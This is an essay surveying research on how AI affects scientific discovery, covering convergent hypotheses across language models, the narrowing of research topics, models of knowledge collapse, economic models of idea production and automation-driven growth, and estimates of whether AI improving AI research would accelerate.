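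These results don't completely favour Deutsch. Solving an assigned problem can still take a great deal of invention. Nobody told Claude that the chain of theta lifts should have length √X, and a guess that later passes a proof checker looks very much like conjecture and criticism, with a machine doing the criticism. In August Claude also recognized that a result nobody had asked for was worth writing up. Deutsch's own standard is not entirely consistent either. He told the same interviewers that the sign of a true artificial person would be a published theory of what general intelligence is, not anything in the machine, yet he accepted Altman's test, which a machine could pass without anyone having such a theory.

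AI systems have most clearly shown combination, one of Boden's three kinds of creativity. The unit distance proof applied algebraic number theory to a question in geometry, and much of the Riemann proof, as far as anyone can tell, also combines ideas that mathematicians already had. The Jacobian counterexample and the improved bound on the zeta function's zeros are examples of exploration, at a level few people could match. No result so far is a clear case of transformation, in which a new concept changes the questions researchers can ask.

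The Riemann proof may yet contain an idea that mathematicians can use on problems unrelated to prime numbers. They eventually used the square roots of negative numbers beyond the problems where they first appeared, but that took 27 years to begin, and the Riemann proof has been public for about two weeks.

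## Whether using AI narrows what people study and understand

AI could make every researcher more productive and still slow progress, if it leads them all to try the same ideas. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible approaches and 100 teams each pick one at random. On average, they will try about 95 different approaches. If the teams instead follow an AI system that always suggests one of the same 20, they will try at most 20. With 1,000 teams, there would be ten times as many papers but still at most 20 approaches, whereas teams choosing at random would try about 632.

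Crowding can help if one of the 20 suggestions solves the problem. The teams that follow the AI's advice will then probably find the solution sooner, and their duplicate work will serve as replication. But if the solution is among the other 980, adding more teams to the 20 doesn't help.

### Twelve models with similar hypotheses

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how far different models converge, in an experiment they call the hypothesis hivemind. Twelve models, three each from Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and OpenAI, read 50 papers on AI for materials science and 52 on biology. For each paper, each model made ten attempts at proposing a new hypothesis to extend it. For comparison, the models also tried to recover each paper's hypothesis from a summary of its experiments. That task has a definite answer,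 so the responses should be similar.

Another model then turned each of the 24,480 hypotheses into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is close to 1 for texts with nearly the same meaning and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

| Hypotheses compared | Materials science | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering a paper's hypothesis, models from different companies | 0.77 | 0.81 |
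| New hypotheses for the same paper, one model | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| New hypotheses for the same paper, models from different companies | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| New hypotheses for different papers | 0.39 | 0.30 |

Asking another company's model therefore added only a little variety. The low scores in the last row show that the measure distinguishes between scientific topics. The average length of a model's hypotheses only weakly predicted how much they resembled those of other models, so length doesn't explain the similarity.

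Bisht and colleagues also estimated how many different ideas a set of ten hypotheses contains. Their measure is 1 if all ten are identical and 10 if they have nothing in common. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model counted as 2.9 ideas, and a set with one hypothesis from each of ten models counted as 3.6. For biology, the figures were 2.6 and 3.1.

The experiment had no human comparison group, so it shows that the models resemble one another, but not that they are less varied than people. Ten scientists asked to extend the same paper would write about similar things too. Cosine similarity can also miss differences that matter to a scientist. For example, the hypotheses that a protein speeds up cell growth and that it slows growth would probably score as similar, though they predict opposite results.

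Bisht and colleagues suspect that models converge because training on human preferences favours familiar answers. That would fit the results, but models that learned from much the same text might converge anyway. Testing the explanation would require comparing models before and after preference training. Bisht and colleagues worry, for example, that models asked for better battery electrolytes would keep proposing the two or three families of material that dominate the literature. If papers based on those proposals became training data, model collapse could narrow the range further.

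### Gains for individuals, less variety for the group

People who take ideas from AI can converge in the same way. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked 293 people to write very short stories. They randomly assigned writers to work alone, to have the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or to have the option of up to five. Readers rated the stories of writers who could request five ideas as about 8% more novel than those of people who worked alone, and the least creative writers gained the most. Each writer therefore had a good reason to use AI, but the AI-assisted stories were more like one another than the stories people wrote alone.

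In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) found a similar conflict in science. Their study, which *Nature* accepted in a later version, covers 41.3 million papers from six natural sciences between 1980 and 2025. A language model identified 310,957 of them, or 0.75%, as using AI. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

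Some of this gap may exist because productive scientists adopt new tools sooner. The gap remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge they cannot fully establish cause and effect.

To compare the range of topics, the researchers represented each paper as a point in a space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then measured the diameter of the region that a sample of papers covered. The median diameter was 4.63% smaller for papers that used AI than for other papers. The difference appeared in all six sciences and in more than 70% of their subfields.

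Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Researchers in an emerging field usually respond to one another's work, but Hao and colleagues found that popular AI papers attract what they call "lonely crowds", whose members sometimes nearly duplicate work they don't cite.

Data availability seems to explain much of the crowding. Topics with plenty of data attracted more AI research, while a topic's funding and earlier impact had almost no relation to how much scientists used AI on it. Bisht and colleagues connect this preference for data-rich topics to the McNamara fallacy, in which people measure what is easy to measure and treat everything else as unimportant. In battery research, for instance, it is much easier for a program to optimize how well a material conducts ions than how well a factory could produce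 it.

However, Hao and colleagues also found that the work citing a typical AI paper covers a 3.46% wider range of topics than the work citing a typical non-AI paper. So although AI papers are more concentrated as a group, a typical one leads to slightly more varied research.

### A model of knowledge collapse

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, show mathematically how AI that helps every individual could still erode what a community knows. A doctor, for example, needs general knowledge of diseases and specific knowledge of the patient. In their model, studying a case produces both. The doctor benefits from learning about the patient, while the general lessons add to a stock of knowledge that everyone shares. Each person's contribution is so small that nobody considers it when deciding how hard to study.

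In the basic version, AI supplies only advice about the specific case. Better advice makes studying less worthwhile, so people study less and add less to the shared stock. If X_t is the precision of shared knowledge in generation t and e_t is each person's effort, then

1/X_{t+1} = 1/(X_t + a e_t) + d

Here a is larger when more people pool what they learn, and d measures how much the world changes between generations. These changes make old knowledge less accurate.

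Suppose d is 0.1, X is 5 and people's effort adds 5. The right-hand side is 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so X stays at 5. If AI halves people's effort, X falls to about 4.3 in the next generation and would eventually settle near 3.9 if effort fell no further. But specific knowledge depends on general knowledge to be useful, so as X falls, studying becomes less rewarding and effort falls again.

When X is close to zero, this spiral continues if a 1% fall in the reward for effort reduces effort by more than 4%, and stops if it reduces effort by less. This is because the effort needed to maintain X is proportional to X², while the reward is proportional to √X. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by 6%, effort is proportional to (√X)⁶, or X³. Halving X then cuts effort to an eighth but the effort needed only to a quarter, so knowledge keeps disappearing. If a 1% fall in the reward reduces effort by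 only 2%, halving X cuts effort to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so knowledge recovers.

Below that line, more accurate AI reduces shared knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. Above it, a small stock of knowledge shrinks to zero, while a large one can last only if the AI's accuracy stays below a threshold. Beyond that threshold, shared knowledge collapses whatever its initial size. Pooling knowledge among more people raises the threshold, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

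Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate how strongly effort responds. A response of 4% is large, since a 10% fall in the reward would cut effort by about a third. They do cite evidence that people contribute less to shared sources. Activity has fallen on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, and on Wikipedia in areas that ChatGPT covers well. Those declines support the first step of the argument, but people may be learning the same things elsewhere.

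The assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge suits a personal assistant better than a system that proves theorems. When Acemoglu and colleagues let AI produce some general knowledge by itself in their model, some general knowledge survives even in the worst outcome. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and that generations never overlap. Real communities include people who study because they enjoy it and older people who teach the young, and either group could keep knowledge from vanishing. The earlier model in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* lets people seek out unusual sources if they think the benefit will justify the effort.

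In its summary of Acemoglu and colleagues' paper, MIT's Stone Center recommends a temporary moratorium on AI agents while public knowledge recovers, then a permanent cap on the agents' accuracy. These measures are drastic, and they're based on a response nobody has measured. Better ways of pooling what people learn would help under any of the model's assumptions, without making anyone's advice worse.

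### Correct results that nobody understands

Even a varied set of discoveries may do little for later research if nobody understands them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's count. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

One of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely efficient algorithms can approximate the best solutions to many optimization problems. Aaronson's wife, Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for years. She could not read the paper without AI help and called one of its central constructions "alien craziness". A computer had checked the proof, so she had little reason to doubt the result, but she still suspected that a more natural proof might exist.

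STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, changed its rules for 2027 because, its committee says, AI now lets people solve important open problems without understanding them or knowing why anyone studies them. Such authors probably couldn't answer questions about their result or say what to investigate next. The conference received about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. The committee thought it reasonable to expect 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, and STOC's public list shows 1,665.

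STOC's call for papers limits each author to five submissions, and both the papers and their authors' names are public. Authors may use AI but must disclose substantive use. They must also submit a 20-to-30-minute video explaining the work and what is new in it. At 25 minutes each, 1,665 videos would take almost 700 hours to watch, or about seven hours for each of the committee's 99 members. That is manageable, but checking that authors understand their own papers doesn't give other people time to understand them.

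Universities have a similar problem when they hire. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) endorses a proposal from a group of theory faculty that departments consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and closely examine how well the candidate understands them. He expects candidates to word disclosures of AI use carefully, and perhaps misleadingly, once those disclosures affect hiring.

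Some uses of a discovery don't require understanding it. *Verification Is Not Knowledge* (Hullman, 2026) describes a thought experiment by Terence Tao in which an AI-discovered cancer treatment has passed its final clinical trial, but nobody understands how the AI found it. It would make sense for a dying patient to take it. But a researcher who wants to adapt the treatment to another cancer would need to know why it works, or would need an AI system that could adapt it.

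AI systems may increasingly be able to build on existing work, as the Riemann proof's use of OpenAI's earlier result suggests. If so, people's lack of understanding would limit their own contributions more than overall progress. AI tools can also help people read difficult proofs, as Moshkovitz found. But people still choose better research questions than AI agents do, and they cannot easily choose the next question about a result they don't understand.

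### Ways to keep ideas varied

Better prompts can recover some of the lost variety. Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick and Christian Terwiesch found in *Prompting Diverse Ideas* (2024) that GPT-4's ideas for new products were less varied than those of groups of people. The most effective prompt, which brought the variety close to that of the human groups, told the model to list short ideas first, then revise them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then describe them. The method may work less well in research, because scientific hypotheses also have to fit the evidence, which makes them harder to vary than product ideas.

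Using several models helps less, judging by the hivemind experiment. Bisht and colleagues propose a public register where AI systems would record each hypothesis before testing it. Developers could then train later systems to avoid repeating what others had tried. Nobody has tested this proposal. Agents rewarded for unusual hypotheses would also need some constraint to keep them from proposing nonsense, as novelty search does in an open maze.

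Generating varied ideas won't help if laboratories test only the most conventional ones. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI agents from different institutions coordinate their use of scarce money and equipment, partly to avoid redundant work and keep projects diverse. A funder could, for instance, reserve a tenth of its experiments for hypotheses very different from the rest, though more experiments would then fail.

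AI may also widen research by making distant fields easier to enter. Jeannot points out that language models learn from every discipline, so they can connect fields that few people know equally well, as in the unit distance proof. A biologist who needs an unfamiliar branch of statistics can now get help in minutes. This could offset some of the crowding. But if the biologist used the new method on the same popular topic, much of the benefit would not show up in Hao and colleagues' measure of range.

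### A shift in attention or a lasting decline

So far the data show a shift in attention, but they don't show that science as a whole covers less ground than it would have without AI. Hao and colleagues compare AI papers with other papers, which make up more than 99% of the total. Those other papers may still give as much attention as before to the topics that AI papers neglect. Most of the evidence also concerns older kinds of AI, and Hao and colleagues call their results for the period since 2023 preliminary.

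The shift will matter more as AI use spreads. *Quo Vadis?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites an estimate of about 80,000 AI-related publications in the natural sciences in 2025, over a quarter more than in 2024. But if researchers crowd into certain topics because data on them are available, new instruments and datasets could draw them to other topics within a few years.

A loss of expertise would be harder to reverse. Jeannot fears that if AI does in hours what takes a doctoral student three years, universities will train fewer students, and eventually too few people will be able to correct the AI. In Hao and colleagues' data, teams that used AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 in other teams. But smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer trainees overall, and junior scientists who used AI were more likely than others to later lead their own projects.

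## Economic models of whether ideas run out

Training fewer researchers would do little harm if each could discover more and more, but a lot of harm if new ideas were getting harder to find. Economists have modelled the relationship between researchers and ideas since the 1990s, mainly to explain why incomes grow. In their models, an idea is anything that lets people produce more from the same resources, such as a better engine or a new drug, so the models describe technology much better than pure mathematics or history.

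Ideas differ from most goods because any number of people can use the same one at once. Romer (1990), in *Endogenous Technological Change*, built a theory of growth on this property, which he calls nonrivalry. In one of his examples, a firm spends 10,000 hours designing a 20-megabyte disk drive and then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. A second factory with another 100 workers would double its output without any new design work. If the firm had spent 20,000 hours on the design, it could have made 30-megabyte drives. Doubling the design hours, factories and workers would therefore triple the storage it produces.

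Teaching a second person to add takes as much work as teaching the first, and the skill disappears when its owner dies. Everyone can share a design, however, so average income depends on the total stock of ideas rather than the number of ideas per person. A larger population can therefore make everybody richer, provided that more people means more researchers.

### The idea production function

In the standard model,

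new ideas per year = θ × S^λ × A^φ

where A is the existing stock of ideas, S is research effort (roughly, the number of researchers) and θ is a constant that sets how productive research is overall. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas, but if λ is 0.75 they find only 1.68 times as many. The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. A φ above 0 means that existing knowledge helps, as calculus helped physicists. If φ is below 0, the main effect of earlier researchers was to use up the easy ideas.

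Nobody can count ideas directly, so economists usually infer A from productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth of ideas:

g = θ × S^λ / A^(1−φ)

If φ is below 1, growth slows as A gets larger unless research effort also increases. Growth is steady only when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast. If research effort grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn and the bottom at (1−φ)g, so the long-run growth rate is

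g = λn / (1−φ)

For example, if λ is 1 and φ is −2, research effort has to grow by 3% a year to keep ideas growing by 1% a year. If ideas start out growing faster than 1%, the bottom of the fraction grows faster than the top until the growth of ideas falls back to 1%.

A constant number of researchers would still make progress, but ever more slowly. With the same λ and φ, the cube of the stock of ideas, A³, rises by a fixed amount each year. If ideas initially grow by 1% a year, that amount is 3% of the starting value of A³, so the stock takes 233 years to double and another 1,867 years to double again. The stock grows without limit, in the same way as discoveries do under Avestimehr and colleagues' cost law, with 1−φ in place of α.

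Romer's model in effect sets φ to 1. The stock of ideas then drops out of the growth equation, so a constant number of researchers produces the same percentage growth forever.

### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020) tested whether φ could be 1. It measured research effort as the number of highly educated workers that research spending could have hired. If φ were 1, as Romer assumed, research productivity (here, percentage growth divided by effort) would stay constant.

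"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" reports that research productivity fell in almost every area it covers. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so productivity there fell by about 6.8% a year. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. It also fell in more than 85% of the firms in the study.

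These cases could mislead if old technologies run out of improvements while researchers keep inventing new ones, as electric power followed steam. Bloom and colleagues therefore also looked at the whole US economy. Since the 1930s, research effort has risen 23-fold while productivity growth has fallen by a little less than half, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. This figure is rough because the spending data include music and films and leave out foreign research that benefits Americans. But the errors would have to be enormous to produce this result if research productivity were actually constant.

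A comment in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" After 25 doublings, chips are over 30 million times as dense as they were, so the next doubling unsurprisingly takes more people. If we count transistors added to a chip per researcher instead of percentage growth, research productivity has risen almost two-million-fold. Bloom and colleagues partly anticipate this objection by suggesting that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

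The objection works for chips but not for the economy. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Charles Jones, 2021) reports estimates that imply a φ of about 0.8 for chips, so earlier advances did make it easier to add transistors. For the US economy, φ is about −2 if λ is 1. Even if productivity had grown by 2% a year for 75 years, it would have risen only 4.4-fold, far too little to offset a 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher. So ideas for raising national income seem to be getting harder to find on either measure.

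Incomes kept growing because research effort grew so much, and much of that increase cannot be repeated. US income per person has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years. With a φ of −2 and a λ of 1, population growth of 1% a year would sustain income growth of only a third of a percent a year. Jones attributes only about 20% of US growth since 1950 to population growth. Most of the rest came from more education, better use of resources and talent, and a rising share of people doing research. None of these changes can continue forever, though Jones thinks many talented people in China and India, and many women everywhere, could still become inventors.

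### Whether papers and patents have become less disruptive

Productivity figures don't show whether researchers are finding fewer ideas or less important ones. In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk argued in *Nature* that new work increasingly extends old work instead of replacing it. They analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents using the CD index, which is an average of scores given to later papers. A later paper scores +1 if it cites the original paper but none of that paper's references, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the references. If six later papers cite only the original paper, two cite both and two cite only the references, the index is (6 − 2)/10, or 0.4.

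A high disruption score suggests that a discovery made earlier work unnecessary. Between 1945 and 2010, the average score for papers fell by more than 90% in every broad field. However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while total publications rose enormously. We would expect this pattern if research productivity were falling but major discoveries were not disappearing.

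In 2024, Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that gaps in the data caused much of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show whether later papers also cite those references, so the paper scores 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such gaps are more common in older records. Suppose that 20% of early papers have no recorded references and the others average 0.05, giving an overall average of 0.24. If better record-keeping cuts the share with no recorded references to 1% and the science doesn't change, the average still falls by three quarters, to about 0.06.

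Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains when they allow for these records. Alexander Petersen and colleagues had raised a separate problem, which is that reference lists have grown longer. When a paper cites more works, later papers are more likely to cite one of them too, which lowers the first paper's index even if it is just as original. These problems make the 90% figure unreliable as a measure of how much science has changed. The evidence from Bloom and colleagues is stronger because it doesn't depend on citations.

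### What happens if the number of researchers falls

In the standard model, long-run growth depends on the population growth rate, n, which could become negative. Jones (2022) notes in *The End of Economic Growth?* that women in rich countries were having about 1.7 children on average, according to 2019 United Nations figures, while a stable population needs slightly more than two.

Suppose again that λ is 1, φ is −2 and ideas initially grow by 1% a year, but that the number of researchers shrinks by 0.5% a year. All future research then adds up to 200 years of work at the current level (1/0.005). Each of those years adds 3% of the starting value to A³, so A³ can rise by at most 600%, to seven times its starting value. The stock of ideas can therefore grow to at most about 1.9 times its present size (the cube root of 7), however long people survive. Half of that growth happens in the first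 86 years or so.

In general, if researchers decline at a rate η and growth starts at g₀, the stock of ideas approaches

A₀ × (1 + (1−φ)g₀ / (λη))^(1/(1−φ))

where A₀ is its starting level. Even Romer's assumption that φ is 1 doesn't prevent stagnation. The limit is then e^(g₀/η) times the starting level, which is about 7.4 times in this example.

Jones calls this outcome the Empty Planet, because living standards level off while the population gradually vanishes. If the population is instead stable, even if small, its stock of ideas keeps growing without limit. Jones also lets families choose how many children to have, and finds that a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can become trapped in the Empty Planet outcome, even if it then adopts the best possible policy.

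The conclusion depends on the decline continuing indefinitely. Well before the planet emptied, birth rates might recover, or groups with large families might come to make up most of the population.

### Adding AI researchers

Research effort could also come from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year. They get the second figure by multiplying two yearly trends: a tenfold fall in the cost of running a model of given ability, and 2.5-fold growth in the computing power available to run models.

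A far slower rate would still make n positive. Suppose human researchers decline by 0.5% a year, while AI systems start by supplying 1% as much effort as people and their contribution grows by 10% a year. Total effort falls for about 16 years and then rises, and AI supplies more effort than people after about 46 years. Eventually n approaches 10%. With a φ of −2, ideas then grow by about 3% a year in the long run instead of levelling off.

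AI prevents stagnation in this model only while its research effort keeps growing. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the largest training runs can grow another 10,000-fold before reaching limits such as the supply of power. Better algorithms could raise the increase in effective training compute to ten-million-fold. If total research effort rose by that much and then stopped growing, the stock of ideas would grow 67-fold in the first year, slightly more than double over the next nine years, and slightly more than double again over the next 90.

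A 67-fold rise in productivity in one year is hard to believe, which suggests that the model leaves out something important. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that such models measure all research in the same units, which implies that enough novices could replace one top researcher, however hard the problem. It mentions an alternative model by Cunningham and Shetty, in which discoveries are apples on a tree and AI can pick only those below a certain height. Millions of extra pickers would quickly clear the lower branches, but further progress would depend on whether AI could learn to reach higher. AI agents' results on open-ended research support this objection, since the agents ran hundreds of experiments but did not judge well which hypotheses to abandon.

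### Ideas as combinations of older ideas

The standard model takes φ as given. The economist Martin Weitzman explained in *Recombinant Growth* (1998) why new ideas might become more plentiful as knowledge grows. If each new idea combines two old ones, 100 ideas can form 4,950 pairs and 1,000 ideas can form 499,500, so ten times as many ideas give about a hundred times as many pairs. If a fixed share of pairs were useful and testing them cost nothing, knowledge would grow faster than exponentially.

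But testing takes time and money. If an economy can test 1,000 pairs a year and 1% of them are useful, it gets ten useful ideas a year whether 4,000 pairs are waiting or 400,000. In Weitzman's model, useful ideas raise income and some of that income pays for more testing, so growth eventually settles at a rate that depends on how much people invest. Potential ideas never run out in the model, so growth is limited by the capacity to turn them into something usable.

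Weitzman's assumption that a fixed share of combinations works is optimistic, because most combinations of existing things are useless. In *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Charles Jones asked whether the growing number of combinations, which he calls recipes, could make up for good ones being very rare. He assumed that the quality of recipes follows a distribution with a thin tail. In the simplest case, each extra point of quality makes a recipe about 2.7 times as rare. The best of K recipes then has an average quality of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/K, which grows slowly as K increases.

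However, a recipe can include or leave out each available ingredient, so N ingredients allow 2^N recipes:

| Ingredients | Possible recipes | Average quality of the best |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.5 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 14.4 |
| 40 | about 1 trillion | 28.3 |

In Jones's model, doubling the number of ingredients nearly doubles the quality of the best recipe. If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage, so does quality, even though good recipes are extremely rare. But finding ingredients at that pace requires more and more research effort.

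Researchers also have to find the best recipe. With 300 ingredients, there are far more recipes than they could ever try. If they can test only a fixed number each year, quality again grows only as the logarithm of time, and Weitzman's limit applies again. A good theory helps by ruling out most recipes before anyone tests them. AI could help in the same way, but better predictions would then matter much more than more suggestions, as in the example of molecules that cost $99 each to test.

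### When automation makes growth explode

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in 2019 what would happen if machines did all the work. In one case, machines do all the research, and research effort S rises in proportion to the stock of ideas A because better ideas make the machines cheaper. The idea production function then makes the number of new ideas per year proportional to A^(λ+φ). If λ + φ is more than 1, growth keeps accelerating, and in the equations A becomes infinite after a finite time. But if λ is 1 and φ is −2, the sum is −1 and growth slows, even though research is fully automated. AI research is a special case because it improves the same machines that do the research.

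Automating the rest of the economy adds another feedback loop. Suppose machines make all goods, including more machines, and each produces half its value every year. If people invest 20% of output in new machines and 5% of machines wear out each year, the number of machines grows by 5% a year (0.2 × 0.5 − 0.05). If new ideas double the output of each machine, the growth rate rises to 15%. The extra machines can do more research, which raises output per machine again, so growth accelerates even if φ is −2. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production alone would greatly raise growth, whereas automating research alone might not.

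One task that is hard to automate can prevent all this. Suppose a research project takes one month of thinking followed by one month of experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times as fast, the project takes 1.1 months, so a laboratory completes about 1.8 times as many projects. If the thinking becomes instantaneous, the laboratory completes twice as many, and it can then do more only by running experiments faster or running more of them at the same time.

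Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such tasks weak links. How much they matter depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. If AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

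(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The two-month project corresponds to a σ of 0.5 and an s of 0.5, which gives the same factor of two. Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3 for the whole economy. They suppose that AI takes over all the work people could do remotely at a computer, which they put at about a third of the economy's costs. Infinite productivity at that work would raise output by only 18%. With a σ of 0.75, output would more than triple, so the result depends heavily on σ, which is difficult to measure.

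The calculation also assumes the displaced workers stay idle. If they and their equipment moved to the remaining tasks and were equally productive there, output would rise by nearly 80% instead of 18%. Many office workers would be less productive working as electricians or nurses, at least at first, so the actual increase would probably be between these two figures.

The most important long-run question is whether any essential task can never be automated. If 5% of tasks always needed people and machines could do unlimited amounts of the rest, Jones and Tonetti's model implies that output would rise about 3.6-fold. Growth would then fall to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which they put at 0.5% a year. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) separates tasks that are very expensive to automate from those that no amount of computing could automate. If computing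 power keeps growing without limit, only the second kind can preserve a need for human labour. Research tasks of that kind are hard to name. But even fully automated research would have bottlenecks, such as the time cells take to grow.

### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Jones and Tonetti simulated two futures. In the first, machines keep improving as fast as they have across American private business since 1950, about 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Economic growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

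The slow forecast is uncertain because the model's long-run growth rate is very sensitive to Φ, which measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself. That rate is Φn/(1−Φ), where n is the population growth rate. Jones and Tonetti estimate a Φ of 0.95 from the private business data. With population growth of 1% a year, the economy would eventually grow by 19% a year, although reaching that rate would take a very long time. If Φ were 0.9, the eventual rate would be 9%, and if it were 1 or more, growth would explode. An error of 0.05 is quite possible, because the estimate depends partly on ChatGPT's judgments of when each task became automated, a method that Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic".

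We might not learn the answer in the next few decades either. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, an economy where 3% of tasks can never be automated is indistinguishable for 75 years from one where machines eventually do everything.

Their critics mostly object to the assumed pace of automation. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because AI will take over tasks sooner than past trends suggest. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

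In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy where discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. Growth explodes if these two effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) contrasts this result with models in which slowly improving human work holds growth back. The six-year figure seems much less reliable than the general condition, because it comes from a simple simulation that extends recent trends well beyond anything observed.

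Both models can be right given their assumptions, but they disagree about how quickly AI can take over the remaining tasks, which probably varies by field. Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how severe the bottlenecks are. In drug development, for example, if clinical trials take six years out of ten, doing everything else instantly would make the whole process only 1.7 times as fast. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof in minutes or hours, so the main bottleneck may be choosing the problem. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, similarly notes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert.

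## Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate or level off

AI research is unusual because its results improve the researchers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than anyone at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and could therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe a version that needs no new hardware:

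1. AI systems take over more of the work of developing AI, such as writing code and running experiments.
2. This work produces better software, which makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to run.
3. The same computers can then run more AI researchers, or better ones.
4. Those researchers improve the software faster, and the cycle repeats.

A company can put improved software to work almost at once, whereas better chips depend on factories that take years to build. The AI research workforce could also be enormous. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do research that would take a person one working day. At that rate, the computers could do the work of 20 million researchers, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate could be ten times too high or too low, and it assumes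 that AI systems as good as expert researchers would cost no more to run than current ones.

### The threshold for acceleration

Each improvement in software speeds up later research, but it also uses up one of the easier ideas. Researchers compare the two effects using r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Efficiency here means how much AI work a given computer can do. In the idea production function, r is λ/(1−φ).

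Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and no two systems duplicate each other's work. Doubling efficiency then doubles the speed of research. If r is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the last, so the two effects cancel out. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
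|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With an r of 0.5, efficiency still grows without limit, but the tenth doubling alone takes 512 years. With an r of 2, infinitely many doublings happen within about 41 months in the equations. Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1, because computing has physical limits. So if r is above 1 today, progress would accelerate for a while, but nobody knows for how long.

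For the US economy as a whole, a λ of 1 and a φ of −2 give an r of one third. Research on AI software would need much higher returns to accelerate.

### Estimates on both sides of the threshold

Returns to AI research may be high enough for AI that improves AI to accelerate. This requires r, a measure of those returns, to be above 1. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r from the history of three fields of AI. Its central estimate is 1.89 for language models, with a 90% interval from 1.07 to 3.21, and 1.26 for computer vision, with an interval from 0.73 to 2.09. For reinforcement learning, the interval runs from 0.38 to 2.71. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* lists an estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, which is below the threshold.

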